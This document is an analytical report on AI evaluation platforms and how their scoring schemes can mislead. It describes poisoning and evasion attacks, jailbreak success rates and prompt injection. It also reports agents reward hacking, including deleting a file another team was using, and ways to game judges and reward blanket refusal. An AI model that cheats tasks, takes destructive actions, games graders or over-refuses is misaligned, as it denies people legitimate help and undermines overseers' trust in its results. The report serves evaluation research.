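
### How Dioptra runs an experiment

Comparing attacks and defences takes many runs. Five attacks, four defences, three models and two data sets make 120 combinations, and trying each attack at ten strengths raises that to 1,200. NIST's *Motivation* calls this a "combinatorial explosion" and presents Dioptra, the agency's free test platform, as a way to explore and track the combinations.

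A Dioptra experiment consists of reusable parts. The smallest is a task, a Python function that performs one step, such as training a model or measuring its accuracy. A plugin groups related tasks. An entrypoint links tasks into a workflow, and a job is one run of an entrypoint with particular settings. In an example from NIST's *Workflow Architecture*, one entrypoint prepares a data set, trains a model and saves it, while another loads a data set, computes an attack and saves the altered data.

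A carmaker could use these two entrypoints to find out whether adding noise to the training images protects a model that reads road signs from attacks. It would run the first entrypoint twice, with and without the noise, and the second once for each attack. A third entrypoint would test each model on each set of altered images and record the error rate. The carmaker could try a stronger attack by changing one setting and submitting new jobs.

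Before a run, Dioptra checks that the parts are compatible. NIST's *Entrypoints Explanation* gives the example of a task that needs a table but receives text, which the software flags. Each job then joins a queue. According to NIST's *Architecture Overview*, a worker (a self-contained package with all the software the job needs) picks up the job, runs it and records the metrics and any files it produces.

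Dioptra also saves a snapshot of the parts and a full history of the inputs, so another team can repeat the experiment. This makes it easier to tell whether a lower error rate comes from the defence or from a change in some other setting. But a defence tested only against weak attacks will look good every time somebody repeats the test.

### Attacks and defences

NIST's documentation groups attacks on conventional models into three categories. Evasion attacks alter the input to a trained model, as the sticker does. Poisoning attacks alter the training data, for example by adding mislabelled pictures so that the model learns to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Privacy attacks query a model to discover details of its training data or to replicate the model.

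Schwerdtner and colleagues define key risk indicators only for perturbed inputs, so the indicators can cover evasion but not poisoning or privacy attacks. Dioptra can test all three because its users can attach tasks at any stage, including training. For the same reason, it can test both defences that change how the model learns and those that clean the input before it reaches the model.

According to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*, Dioptra was originally a tool for measuring attacks on image classifiers, but users can adapt it to other models, such as speech recognition. Attacks have since changed, and the draft of NIST's new attack taxonomy, released on 9 November 2026, concentrates on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. Dioptra's documentation still cites the 2025 edition of the taxonomy.

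### Dioptra's place in risk management

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, has four functions. Organisations set policies and responsibilities under Govern, identify the context and its risks under Map, assess those risks under Measure, and decide what to do about them under Manage. NIST's *Dioptra* places the platform under Measure, where it helps organisations assess, analyse and track the benefits and harms they have identified. An organisation could track these by running the same entrypoint on every new version of a model, including a retrained or quantized copy.

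The organisation has to supply the scenarios, their likelihoods and the damage, mostly through its work under Map. NIST describes Dioptra as primarily a platform for running custom code, so a user who wants key risk indicators has to write the loss function and the weighted sum as tasks, and choose the threshold.

NIST lists Dioptra 1.1.0, released on 19 February 2026, as the current version. NIST intends Dioptra for developers testing their own models, buyers testing a model before acquiring it, and auditors. It also suggests using Dioptra to host competitions and to give red teams access to a model in a controlled environment, but the software so far has only user authentication, with access controls "coming soon".

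Evidence of use outside NIST is harder to find. The OECD catalogue's entry, *Dioptra*, lists no use cases. NIST's work continues, and NCCoE (2026) planned to demonstrate Dioptra on genomic data during the year and to add features that help users design experiments. A June webinar on genomic data included a session on the platform.

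## AI Verify, Moonshot and COMPL-AI: tests derived from principles and law

Dioptra's users decide what to test. Other platforms derive their tests from a list of ethical principles or a law, so that a company can show customers or regulators some evidence on each point. But terms like "fairness" and "an appropriate level of robustness" do not specify a measurement, so somebody has to choose one, and the result may support a much narrower claim than compliance with the principle or law.

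### From principle to evidence in AI Verify

AI Verify is a testing framework and a set of software tools that the Singapore government launched in May 2022. Companies use it voluntarily, mostly to assess their own systems. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*, each of the framework's principles has one or more testable criteria, each criterion has a process to carry out, and each process has a metric, which can be a number or a document.

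Explainability has two criteria. The first is that the developer helps users understand what drives the model's decisions. The process is to calculate how much each input contributes to a prediction, and the metric is the set of contributions from a tool such as SHAP. The second criterion is that the developer prefers models that are easy to interpret. The process is to document the reasons for choosing the model, and the metric is that document.

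The table lists the 11 principles. The 2023 counts come from AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023), and the current counts come from the foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, which has covered generative AI since May 2025.

| Principle | Process checks, 2023 | Process checks, current | Technical test in the 2023 toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 15 | |
| Explainability | 1 | 1 | contribution of each input |
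| Reproducibility | 15 | 10 | |
| Safety | 9 | 17 | |
| Security | 14 | 14 | |
| Robustness | 7 | 10 | accuracy on altered inputs |
| Fairness | 10 | 6 | error rates by group |
| Data governance | 4 | 4 | |
| Accountability | 8 | 14 | |
| Human agency and oversight | 8 | 9 | |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | 1 | 6 | |
| Total | 85 | 106 | 3 |

A process check requires documentary evidence that the company has done something, such as publishing a privacy policy. This can show that the policy exists, but not that it works. For some principles, documents are the natural evidence. Testing a model can't show, for example, who in the company is responsible for its mistakes. Safety is less clear-cut, because a lender could run safety tests on the model itself, but AI Verify's safety checks cover only whether the company has assessed and reduced the risks.

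### One credit model's report

The sample report describes a fictional company whose model predicts whether loan applicants will default. The data are invented, so the numbers only illustrate what a report looks like. The company loads the model and a test data set, runs the three technical tests and completes the checklist. It answers "yes" to 32 process checks, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24.

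The robustness test alters the test data in ways intended to change the model's predictions. Accuracy falls from 50% to 26%, and the report suggests adding noise to the training data. It does not mention that a coin toss would also be right 50% of the time. A useless model would look robust on this test if its accuracy did not fall.

For the fairness test, the company selects gender as the sensitive feature and uses a decision tree to choose the metrics. One metric is the false discovery rate, the proportion of times a given prediction is wrong. The rates for the two genders differ by 0.04 for one of the model's two predictions and by 0.01 for the other. According to the report, the gap should ideally be close to zero, but the company decides whether these gaps are acceptable.

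The explainability chart shows that eight inputs, including gender and race, account for all of the model's predictions. The report advises the company to consider sharing the list with its stakeholders, or to group the inputs into more generic categories if the details are confidential. It does not address whether a lender should use gender or race. AI Verify's summary of fairness includes making the same decision when an attribute is changed. A model that uses gender could break that rule even if its error rates for men and women were identical. Submitting each application twice with only the gender changed would show whether it does, but none of the three tests does this.

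One process check requires the company to record the distribution of the model's inputs and outputs, so that it can detect any divergence when it retrains the model. The framework gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which BRIO also uses, as one way to compare the distributions. The fictional company marked this check "not applicable".

The report gives no overall verdict. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that the toolkit "does not define ethical standards (i.e. no pass or fail)". According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the first version left out thresholds because AI and its testing methods were changing quickly, and using AI Verify does not guarantee that a system is free from risks or biases. The report shows which questions the company answered and what it measured, but readers have to judge whether the answers are good enough.

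### Testing chatbots with Moonshot

The 2023 toolkit could not test language models. On 31 May 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), one of the agencies behind AI Verify, launched a separate tool for them called Moonshot, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024). Moonshot combines benchmarks, which its documentation compares to exam questions, with red teaming. It can test a model alone or a whole application, such as a bank's chatbot with its own instructions and filters. Users only need to enter an access key to test a well-known model, but they have to write a short piece of code to connect a custom application.

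A recipe in Moonshot is a single benchmark, which combines a set of questions with a metric for grading the answers and can convert the result to a letter grade from A to E. A cookbook is a collection of recipes on one theme. A bank testing a chatbot might use a cookbook with one recipe for harmful requests, one for factual errors and one for questions about its own loans. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot Primer* (2024), the tool includes benchmarks from HELM and BIG-bench, two large public collections, and lets users add their own data, for example on a particular culture. The cut-offs between grades are a convention, so an A does not show that the chatbot is safe enough for the bank's purpose.

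A person or a program can do the red teaming. It produces a set of failures that the developer can try to fix. This set doesn't measure how often the application fails in normal use, because a tester who finds a weakness will keep probing it.

Moonshot had reached version 0.7.6 by February 2026, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. IMDA also offers a version for automated pipelines, which run checks whenever developers change their software. A bank could use it to repeat its safety tests each time it moved its chatbot to a new model, but the tests would not be triggered if the bank's provider changed the model without announcing it. A companion application records process checks for generative AI under the same 11 principles as AI Verify.

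IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* describes good benchmarks and red teaming, and warns that without well-designed tests, "assurance claims will lack credibility". IMDA is gradually adding its recommended tests to Moonshot, and presents the guidance as a first step towards standards.

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The EU AI Act is binding, but many of its strictest duties do not apply yet. These concern high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. For AI built into products such as medical devices and toys, they now apply from 2 August 2028. The law firm Freshfields notes that the technical standards companies need to demonstrate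 conformity would not have been ready in time. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amendment also extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)), which could make tests like BRIO's easier to run.

The missing standards matter because the Act does not specify technical methods. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Standard Setting* explains that experts are expected to supply the details in standards, although companies may rely on their own reading of the law instead. Anyone who wants to test a model against the Act today has to interpret it first.

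### From Article 15 to a score of 0.90

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) offered such an interpretation for language models in *COMPL-AI Framework*. The team, from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, sorted the Act's provisions under the six ethical principles it names, turned the provisions into technical requirements and chose benchmarks for each requirement.

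Article 15, for example, says that high-risk systems must reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The researchers derived a requirement called "robustness and predictability" from this and from a duty to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models. They measured it with five benchmarks:

| What the model has to do | Score | GPT-4 Turbo |
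|---|---|---|
| Answer 500 exam questions altered in ten ways, such as typos and dialect | accuracy on altered questions ÷ accuracy on originals, at most 1 | 1.00 |
| Answer a yes-or-no question after a small change has reversed the correct answer | accuracy | 0.867 |
| Judge whether a film review is positive after a small change has reversed its sentiment | accuracy | 0.985 |
| Forecast a quantity that cannot fall, such as a world record, for five future dates | (1 + ρ) / 2 | 0.78 |
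| Rewrite sentences from its own description of a topic without contradicting itself | consistency | 0.87 |
| Average | | 0.90 |

In the forecasting test, ρ is the rank correlation between the dates and the forecasts. It is 1 if every forecast is higher than the one before and −1 if every forecast is lower.

The first score divides one accuracy by another, so it can be high even when both accuracies are low. A model that guessed at random among the four possible answers would score close to 1, because it would be right about a quarter of the time on both versions. Llama 2-7B, a small model, answered only 47% of the full exam correctly but scored 0.96 for robustness.

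COMPL-AI then averages these scores within each principle, and averages the results to get an overall score. GPT-4 Turbo's 0.90 for robustness and 0.77 for resistance to cyberattacks give 0.83 for the principle of technical robustness and safety. Its average over five principles is 0.84. The sixth principle, human oversight, has no benchmark because the researchers found that it set no technical requirement for the model itself. Each of the five robustness benchmarks therefore makes up a fiftieth of the overall score. If GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0 on the altered exam questions, its overall score would have dropped only to 0.82.

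Missing results can also distort the comparison. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.81 for robustness, apparently well below GPT-4 Turbo, but the researchers could run only the last two benchmarks on it. On those two, Claude averaged 0.815 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.825.

### The first evaluation and the current version

In the first evaluation, published in October 2024, 12 models received overall scores from 0.72 to 0.84. Small models tended to be less robust, and Mistral-7B scored lowest on robustness, at 0.53. All 12 scored at least 0.96 for avoiding toxic content, but none scored above 0.63 for fairness. As with BRIO, a good fairness score may only mean that a model barely distinguishes between people. This could explain why Mistral-7B and Yi-34B got a perfect score on a test of whether a person's sex affects the model's guess about their income.

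Every model scored 1.00 for protecting personal data, because the benchmark detected no memorised data in any of them. Guldimann and colleagues did not have the models' training data, so they had to check for specific people's email addresses without knowing whether that data included them. They judged the privacy and copyright benchmarks largely ineffective, but still included them in the average. Without the privacy and data principle, GPT-4 Turbo's overall score would fall from 0.84 to 0.80.

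By March 2026, ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI were replacing many of the benchmarks in *COMPL-AI*, partly because the old ones had become too easy for newer models. *COMPL-AI* lists 27 benchmarks, nine of which measure general capabilities such as mathematics and programming. Five still test robustness, including a harder exam that replaces the old one. None covers privacy, copyright or watermarks. The three organisations also plan to cover the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. They warn that scores from the old and new versions are not comparable, even on the same benchmark, because the software now grades some answers differently.

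### What a score can prove about a legal duty

Suppose a lender builds a credit assessment system on a language model that scores 0.90 for robustness. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level, and nobody has established whether 0.90 is appropriate for lending. The Article also applies to the whole system, whereas COMPL-AI tests only the model. The Article allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, such as a backup that takes over when the model fails, so a system with a weak model could still meet this requirement. The lender could also break the Act despite using a strong model if it had no risk management or documentation.

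COMPL-AI's test for AI disclosure also covers only part of the legal duty. Article 50 requires providers to design systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI. COMPL-AI tests this with 74 questions that ask the model, in various ways, whether it is human. Yi-34B answered only 36% of them correctly. A company using Yi-34B might still meet the duty by displaying a clear notice above the chat window. Without such a notice, even a model that scored 100% might leave people unaware that it is an AI if they never thought to ask. The benchmark is still useful for checking whether a model passes itself off as human when asked.

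Guldimann and colleagues write that COMPL-AI "is not an official auditing software" and that nobody should interpret its results in a legally binding context. They say they cannot turn the scores into conclusions about compliance until concrete standards exist. INSAIT was less careful when it announced a later study with LatticeFlow, reporting "serious compliance gaps" in distilled versions of DeepSeek's models. Deniz and colleagues also found that distillation had made a DeepSeek model much less robust, but a low benchmark score does not by itself prove a breach of the Act.

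A single missing item can be enough to show that a company has broken the rules, which makes a violation easier to show than full compliance. Guldimann and colleagues concluded that none of the 12 models fully complied, mainly because the developers had disclosed too little about their training data and methods, rather than because of a benchmark score.

Other tests check whether a model breaks the law when it has the chance. The Aithos Research Foundation, a Dutch non-profit, put models through ten scenarios based on the AI Act and the EU's data protection law, including unlawful manipulation and misuse of personal data. Chandler (2026), in *Top AI Models Consistently Break EU Regulations, Study Finds*, reports that the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, complied only 54% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 10%. These failures are more informative than a low robustness score because each one is a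 specific act that a company would have to prevent. But even a perfect result would show only that a model behaves lawfully in those ten scenarios, and the company using it would still have to meet its own duties, such as human oversight and record-keeping.

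## Dynaboard, HELM Safety and AILuminate: combining many tests into one result

COMPL-AI's overall score gives each robustness benchmark a weight of one fiftieth. This weight results from how the researchers grouped the tests, not from a decision about how much robustness to typos, for example, should count. Any platform that combines many tests into one result has to weight them somehow. Dynaboard lets users choose the weights, HELM Safety takes a plain average, and AILuminate pools all the answers and compares the failure rate with that of other systems.

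### Dynaboard: weights the user can change

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) described a platform for evaluating the language models that preceded today's chatbots. Each model did one narrow task, such as deciding whether a review was positive. Developers uploaded their models instead of reporting their own results, and the platform ran every model on the same data and hardware. It measured performance (how often the model was right), speed, memory use, fairness and robustness.

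The fairness and robustness tests needed only the model's outputs. For fairness, the software swapped male and female words, or replaced a name such as "James" with "Jamal", and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. For robustness, it added typing errors or made small changes to the wording, and counted in the same way.

The five results have different units, so Dynaboard converts them all into points of performance before adding them up:

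Dynascore = Σ w_M · M / AMRS_M

M is the model's result on one metric, with memory expressed as gigabytes saved, and w_M is the weight of that metric. AMRS, the average marginal rate of substitution, is an exchange rate borrowed from economics. To calculate it, the software ranks the models by performance, divides the difference in M between each pair of neighbours by their difference in performance, and averages the absolute values. If the rate for memory is 0.5 gigabytes per point, each gigabyte saved is worth 2 points of performance. By default, performance has half the weight and the other four metrics have an eighth each.

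Changing the weights can reverse a ranking. The table applies the formula to the published review-classification results for T5, a large neural network, and FastText, a much simpler and faster model.

| | T5 | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 73.2 | 53.3 |
| Speed, in points of performance | 5.6 | 25.5 |
| Memory saved, in points of performance | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Fairness, in points of performance | 174.6 | 146.7 |
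| Robustness, in points of performance | 71.8 | 60.6 |
| Score with default weights | 68.4 | 56.5 |
| Score with a third each on performance, speed and memory | 27.2 | 28.3 |

The default scores are about 0.9 lower than the published ones for both models, which doesn't affect the ranking. T5 scores well above FastText with the default weights. A user who cares only about performance, speed and memory would choose FastText, and Ma and colleagues show the same reversal in their example.

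The exchange rates can matter more than the weights. Fairness and memory both have a default weight of one eighth, but fairness contributes 22 points to T5's score and memory contributes 0.4. The rates also change whenever somebody adds a model to the leaderboard, so a model's score can change even if the model hasn't. Ma and colleagues therefore ask anyone who reports a Dynascore to include the data set, the weights and the time.

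Dynaboard's developers had doubts about including fairness because a score might give people a false sense that a model was fair, but they decided that an imperfect measure was better than none. Their test covered only men and women and four racial or ethnic groups. Changing a gendered word can also sometimes justify a different answer, for example in a sentence about giving birth. They conclude that the score can reveal room for improvement but cannot show that a model is fair.

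One of the Dynaboard baselines, a program that gives every review the same label, scored 100 for both fairness and robustness. With the default weights, its overall score was 57.9, higher than FastText's 57.4, even though it scored only 36 for performance and FastText scored 53.

### HELM Safety: a plain average

By 2024, researchers had published many safety tests for chatbots, but developers rarely ran the same ones. For *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues selected five benchmarks covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. They looked for published results on these benchmarks for 24 prominent models and found none for 13 of them. They then ran all five benchmarks on all 24 models and released the results in November 2024.

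The table describes the benchmarks and gives two models' scores from version 1.16.0, released in October 2025, as listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025).

| Benchmark | What the model receives | Items in 2024 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | multiple-choice questions that can reveal stereotypes | 58,492 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
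| SimpleSafetyTests | blunt requests involving severe harm | 100 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| HarmBench | harmful requests, for example about cybercrime | 321 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| Anthropic Red Team | attacks that people wrote to make a chatbot misbehave | 38,961 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| XSTest | harmless requests that sound dangerous, and dangerous lookalikes | 450 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Average | | | 0.97 | 0.84 |

BBQ has an answer key, while a judge model rates each reply on the other four benchmarks. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team*, scores range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and include intermediate values, so a partly harmful reply can earn partial credit.

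The published averages match the plain mean of the five benchmark scores, so each benchmark counts for a fifth of the average, however many items it has. One request in SimpleSafetyTests therefore counts as much as 585 BBQ questions.

Grok-4 averaged 0.84 across five tests despite scoring only 0.40 on HarmBench, because its other four scores were all above 0.9. Even if it had scored 0 on HarmBench, its average would still have been 0.76. A company that accepted any model averaging above 0.8 would have deployed a chatbot that often complied with harmful requests.

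Those requests may not have been hard to refuse. Kaiyom and colleagues chose HarmBench to measure how well jailbreaks work, and the original benchmark applies 16 kinds of attack to each request. But Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* notes that HELM Safety 1.17.0, a later version covering 81 models, sends the requests directly. If version 1.16.0 also did this, Grok-4 failed without any jailbreak.

The choice of tests affects the total as much as the averaging does. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) lists results from a sister suite covering operational, content, societal and legal risks, on which Grok-4 averaged 0.40 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.90. That gap of 0.50 compares with 0.13 on HELM Safety. One reason may be that most of HELM Safety has become too easy. Stanford AIMS Lab marks all four of HELM Safety's judge-graded benchmarks as saturated,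 meaning that the best models score close to the maximum.

### AILuminate: grades relative to other systems

MLCommons, a non-profit that also runs speed tests for AI hardware, developed AILuminate with the AI Verify Foundation. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0, which tests chatbots on 12 hazards in three groups:

- Physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
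- Non-physical hazards are nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate and privacy.
- Contextual hazards are sexual content and specialised advice, which may be acceptable in some applications but not others.

AILuminate has 24,000 prompts, half in a practice set for developers and half in a hidden official set that determines the grade. Each set has 1,000 prompts per hazard. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks directly for something harmful. Others imitate a user who knows a little about safeguards and might claim to be a safety researcher. None imitates an expert attacker, and each test is a single prompt and response.

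A group of models called the evaluator labels each answer as violating or not violating the written rules. The score S is the percentage of violating answers, so lower is better. AILuminate divides it by the score of a reference:

S* = S_system / S_reference

The reference comes from the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. AILuminate uses the worse of their two scores. Suppose that score is 1.5%, or 180 violations in 12,000 answers. The grade boundaries are then as follows:

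| Grade | Rule | Violations in 12,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S at most 0.1% | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | S* at most 0.5 | 13 to 90 |
| Good | S* above 0.5 and below 1.5 | 91 to 269 |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to below 3 | 270 to 539 |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more | 540 or more |

A bank's chatbot with 240 violations has a score of 2% and a ratio of 1.33, so its overall grade is Good. But if 60 of those violations came from the 1,000 privacy prompts, where the reference had 15, its privacy ratio is 4 and its privacy grade is Poor. Pooling hides this failure, as HELM Safety's average did, and privacy may matter more than most other hazards to a bank that holds customers' data. AILuminate also reports a grade for each hazard, so the bank can find the problem by checking the privacy grade.

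The relative scale has an advantage over a fixed pass mark because it reflects what developers can already achieve with small, widely available models. However, a chatbot's grade can fall even if the chatbot stays the same. If better small models reduced the reference score to 0.6%, the bank's chatbot would have a ratio of 3.33 and a grade of Poor. Ghosh and colleagues want expectations to rise in this way. A bank comparing its grades from year to year should also compare the violation rates.

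MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists version 1.0 results for systems from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma 2 9B were among those graded Very Good, the top grade on the list, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B were graded Good. MLCommons has since added a French edition. According to its *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the AILuminate family now includes a jailbreak benchmark for text and images, and MLCommons is working on tests for agents.

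AILuminate also requires a company that advertises a grade to use the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the tested system. A company that quantized its model after testing would have to describe the new version as untested.

### Reporting every test separately

A platform can also leave out the overall score. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. Its main page ranks models on individual benchmarks but not overall.

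*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark for reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. Each model works as an agent in 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The gap between it and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be explained by chance.

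The models rank differently on another benchmark, which measures resistance to indirect prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads). Google's newest Gemini models cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic but were among the strongest against injection. Averaging the two results would hide this difference, which matters when choosing a model. A company whose agent reads emails from strangers might reasonably choose one of the Gemini models, while a company whose agent works unsupervised on internal files might not.

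Missing results would also distort an average, as they did in COMPL-AI. The tracker has 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra but only 8 for Gemini 4 Neon. Separate results do make more work for readers, who have to decide which of the 17 benchmarks matter. A sensible compromise is to set a threshold for each important test and use a combined score only to choose among the models that meet every threshold.

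Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, as Faisal notes.

### When the judge is wrong

None of these ways of combining results can correct errors in the grading. Ghosh and colleagues consider the evaluator the largest source of error in AILuminate. A single judge model might favour systems from its own developer, so they use several, some trained specially for the task. Three people labelled each sampled answer for the training data, and the majority decided the final label.

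The developers can also adjust how cautious each judge is, using the entropy of its verdict:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

The sum runs over the two labels, safe and unsafe, and p is the probability that the judge assigns to each. The entropy is 0.08 bits if the judge assigns a 99% probability to safe, and 0.99 bits if it assigns 55%. Verdicts with low entropy are more often correct, so the developers can treat uncertain ones differently.

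AILuminate's developers chose to have the evaluator miss as few violations as possible, even though this causes many false alarms. The same evaluator also judges the reference systems, which Ghosh and colleagues say substantially reduces the effect on grades. Some effect remains, because false alarms pull the ratio of the chatbot's violations to the reference's towards 1. Suppose the evaluator misses 10% of violating answers and wrongly flags 3% of acceptable ones. Out of 12,000 answers each, the chatbot gives 120 violating answers and the reference gives 60, so the true ratio is 2 and the grade should be Fair. The evaluator flags 464 of the chatbot's answers (108 violations and 356 false alarms) and 412 of the reference's (54 violations and 358 false alarms). The measured ratio is 1.13, so the chatbot is graded Good.

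MLCommons has people check a sample of the verdicts, and according to the paper, the uncertainty in a result can span several grades. MLCommons keeps the exact judges secret because developers who knew them could put the same judges inside their chatbot to block every answer that would lower its score. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring the evaluator's errors.

### When the questions leak

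HELM Safety uses published benchmarks, so a model may have learned in training to refuse those requests but not similar ones. AILuminate publishes only a tenth of its practice prompts, keeps the official set confidential and has more prompts in reserve to replace any that leak. The practice and official sets are drawn at random from the same pool, so a system should do about equally well on both. If a chatbot violates the rules on 1% of practice prompts but 3% of official ones, its developer has probably tuned it to the practice set.

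When a tester sends AILuminate's 12,000 hidden prompts to a chatbot on the developer's own servers, the developer receives all of them. This problem is on AILuminate's list of ways its results could become unreliable. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the list grew out of problems that people found in an earlier version of the benchmark, which they feared would give users a false sense of safety.

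Another remedy is to write new questions. TrustEval, a toolkit for testing generative models, produces new test data for each run. Aymara AI, a commercial platform, turns a company's written policy into prompts designed to provoke violations. A bank could supply its rule against promising loan approval and get prompts that try to make its chatbot break it. In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025), the models' average safety scores on Aymara AI's tests ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. The average across models was 95.7% for misinformation, but the models consistently did badly in less clearly defined areas such as privacy.

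New prompts can also expose weaknesses that a fixed set misses. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used software that revised its jailbreaks in response to the target system's answers. The jailbreaks' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

The drawback is that two runs no longer use the same prompts. If a chatbot scores 90% in March and 86% in June, it may have become less safe, or June's prompts may have been harder. To compare an original with its copy, a tester should generate one set of prompts and send it to both.

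### When refusing pays

HELM Safety uses XSTest to check for chatbots that refuse too much. The test penalises excessive caution as well as harmful compliance, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* explains.

The penalty is small, however, because XSTest makes up only a fifth of the average. A chatbot that scored 0.95 on BBQ's multiple-choice questions but refused every other request would get 1.00 on three benchmarks and about 0.5 on XSTest, where roughly half of the prompts should be refused. Its average would be 0.89, higher than Grok-4's, although it would be useless as a chatbot. A separate minimum score for XSTest would exclude it.

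AILuminate has no test for excessive refusal. A chatbot that refused all 12,000 official prompts would have no violations and a grade of Excellent. For medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, the evaluator checks only whether the chatbot refused or added a disclaimer, not whether the advice was correct, so a bank's chatbot could give customers the wrong repayment terms and still pass if it recommended consulting a professional.

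A model can do well on a safety test because it is incompetent rather than cautious. When Ghosh and colleagues tried out tests that combine images and text, some open models appeared "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the request. A later version that understood more might do worse on the same test.

MLCommons tries to prevent deliberate over-refusal by forbidding developers from analysing the hazard categories and tuning a system to refuse questions about them selectively. It can permanently ban a system if the developer breaks this rule. The rule is hard to enforce without access to the developer's training methods, and it does not apply to a chatbot that is overcautious about everything.

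## Inspect: building and running tests of language models and agents

*Inspect* is a free framework for building and running tests of language models and agents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, released it in May 2024 and develops it with Meridian Labs. HELM Safety and AILuminate test chatbots with preset questions, whereas Inspect lets users build their own tests. A bank would need its own test to find out, for example, whether an AI agent will stay out of confidential files. Inspect works with models from more than 20 providers and with models on the tester's own computer.

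### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose the bank wants an agent to work out how much each customer still owes. The agent has access to a folder of payment records and a folder called "staff", which it has been told not to open. The bank wants to know how often the agent gets the balance right and how often it opens the forbidden folder.

An evaluation in Inspect is called a task, and it combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The bank writes its dataset as a table of 200 rows, called samples, each for a different invented customer. One column holds the instruction and another holds the correct answer, such as €8,250.

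The solver is the procedure that produces an answer. For a simple question, it sends the text to the model and collects the reply. For this task, the bank uses Inspect's built-in agent, in which the model repeatedly reasons about the next step, calls a tool and reads the result until it submits an answer. The tools here are a command line and Python. Inspect also has tools for searching the web and editing text.

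The agent's commands run in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the bank's real systems. Inspect copies each customer's files into a fresh sandbox, so a file the agent deletes in one sample is still there in the next. The bank also limits the number of messages, time or money the agent can use, because an agent that gets stuck might otherwise go on indefinitely.

An example in Inspect's tutorial allows 30 messages and three attempts at the answer. These settings affect the result. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of being right on each independent attempt will succeed on 87.5% of samples if it gets three attempts.

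The scorer grades the outcome. One of Inspect's ready-made scorers checks whether the correct answer appears in the agent's submission. This takes little compute but is crude, since "either €8,250 or €9,100" would pass. The bank writes its own scorer to search the agent's commands for any that opened the forbidden folder. An agent that got stuck immediately and ran out of messages would fail the first test and pass the second, so the bank needs to report both results.

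Inspect can run each sample several times, in repeats called epochs, and average the scores. It saves the messages, tool calls and scores in a log that the bank can read. The log might show, for example, that the agent opened the staff folder only when a payment record was missing. The agent would still have failed, but the log would also have revealed a mistake in the test.

### The same parts in other tests

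The bank can use the same three parts to test a chatbot for safety or fairness.

| | Safety questions | Fairness comparison | Agent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | harmful requests, and harmless ones that sound alarming | pairs of loan enquiries that differ only in the customer's name | instructions, files and correct balances |
| Solver | one reply per request | one reply per enquiry | a loop of reasoning and tool calls |
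| Tools and sandbox | none | none | command line and Python in a sandbox |
| Scorer | a judge model with a rubric | a rule that compares the two replies in each pair | a check of the balance and of the files opened |

New users of the safety test may not realize that Inspect's model-based scorers use the tested model to grade its own answers unless the tester specifies another grader. When grading, the model may repeat the mistake it made in answering.

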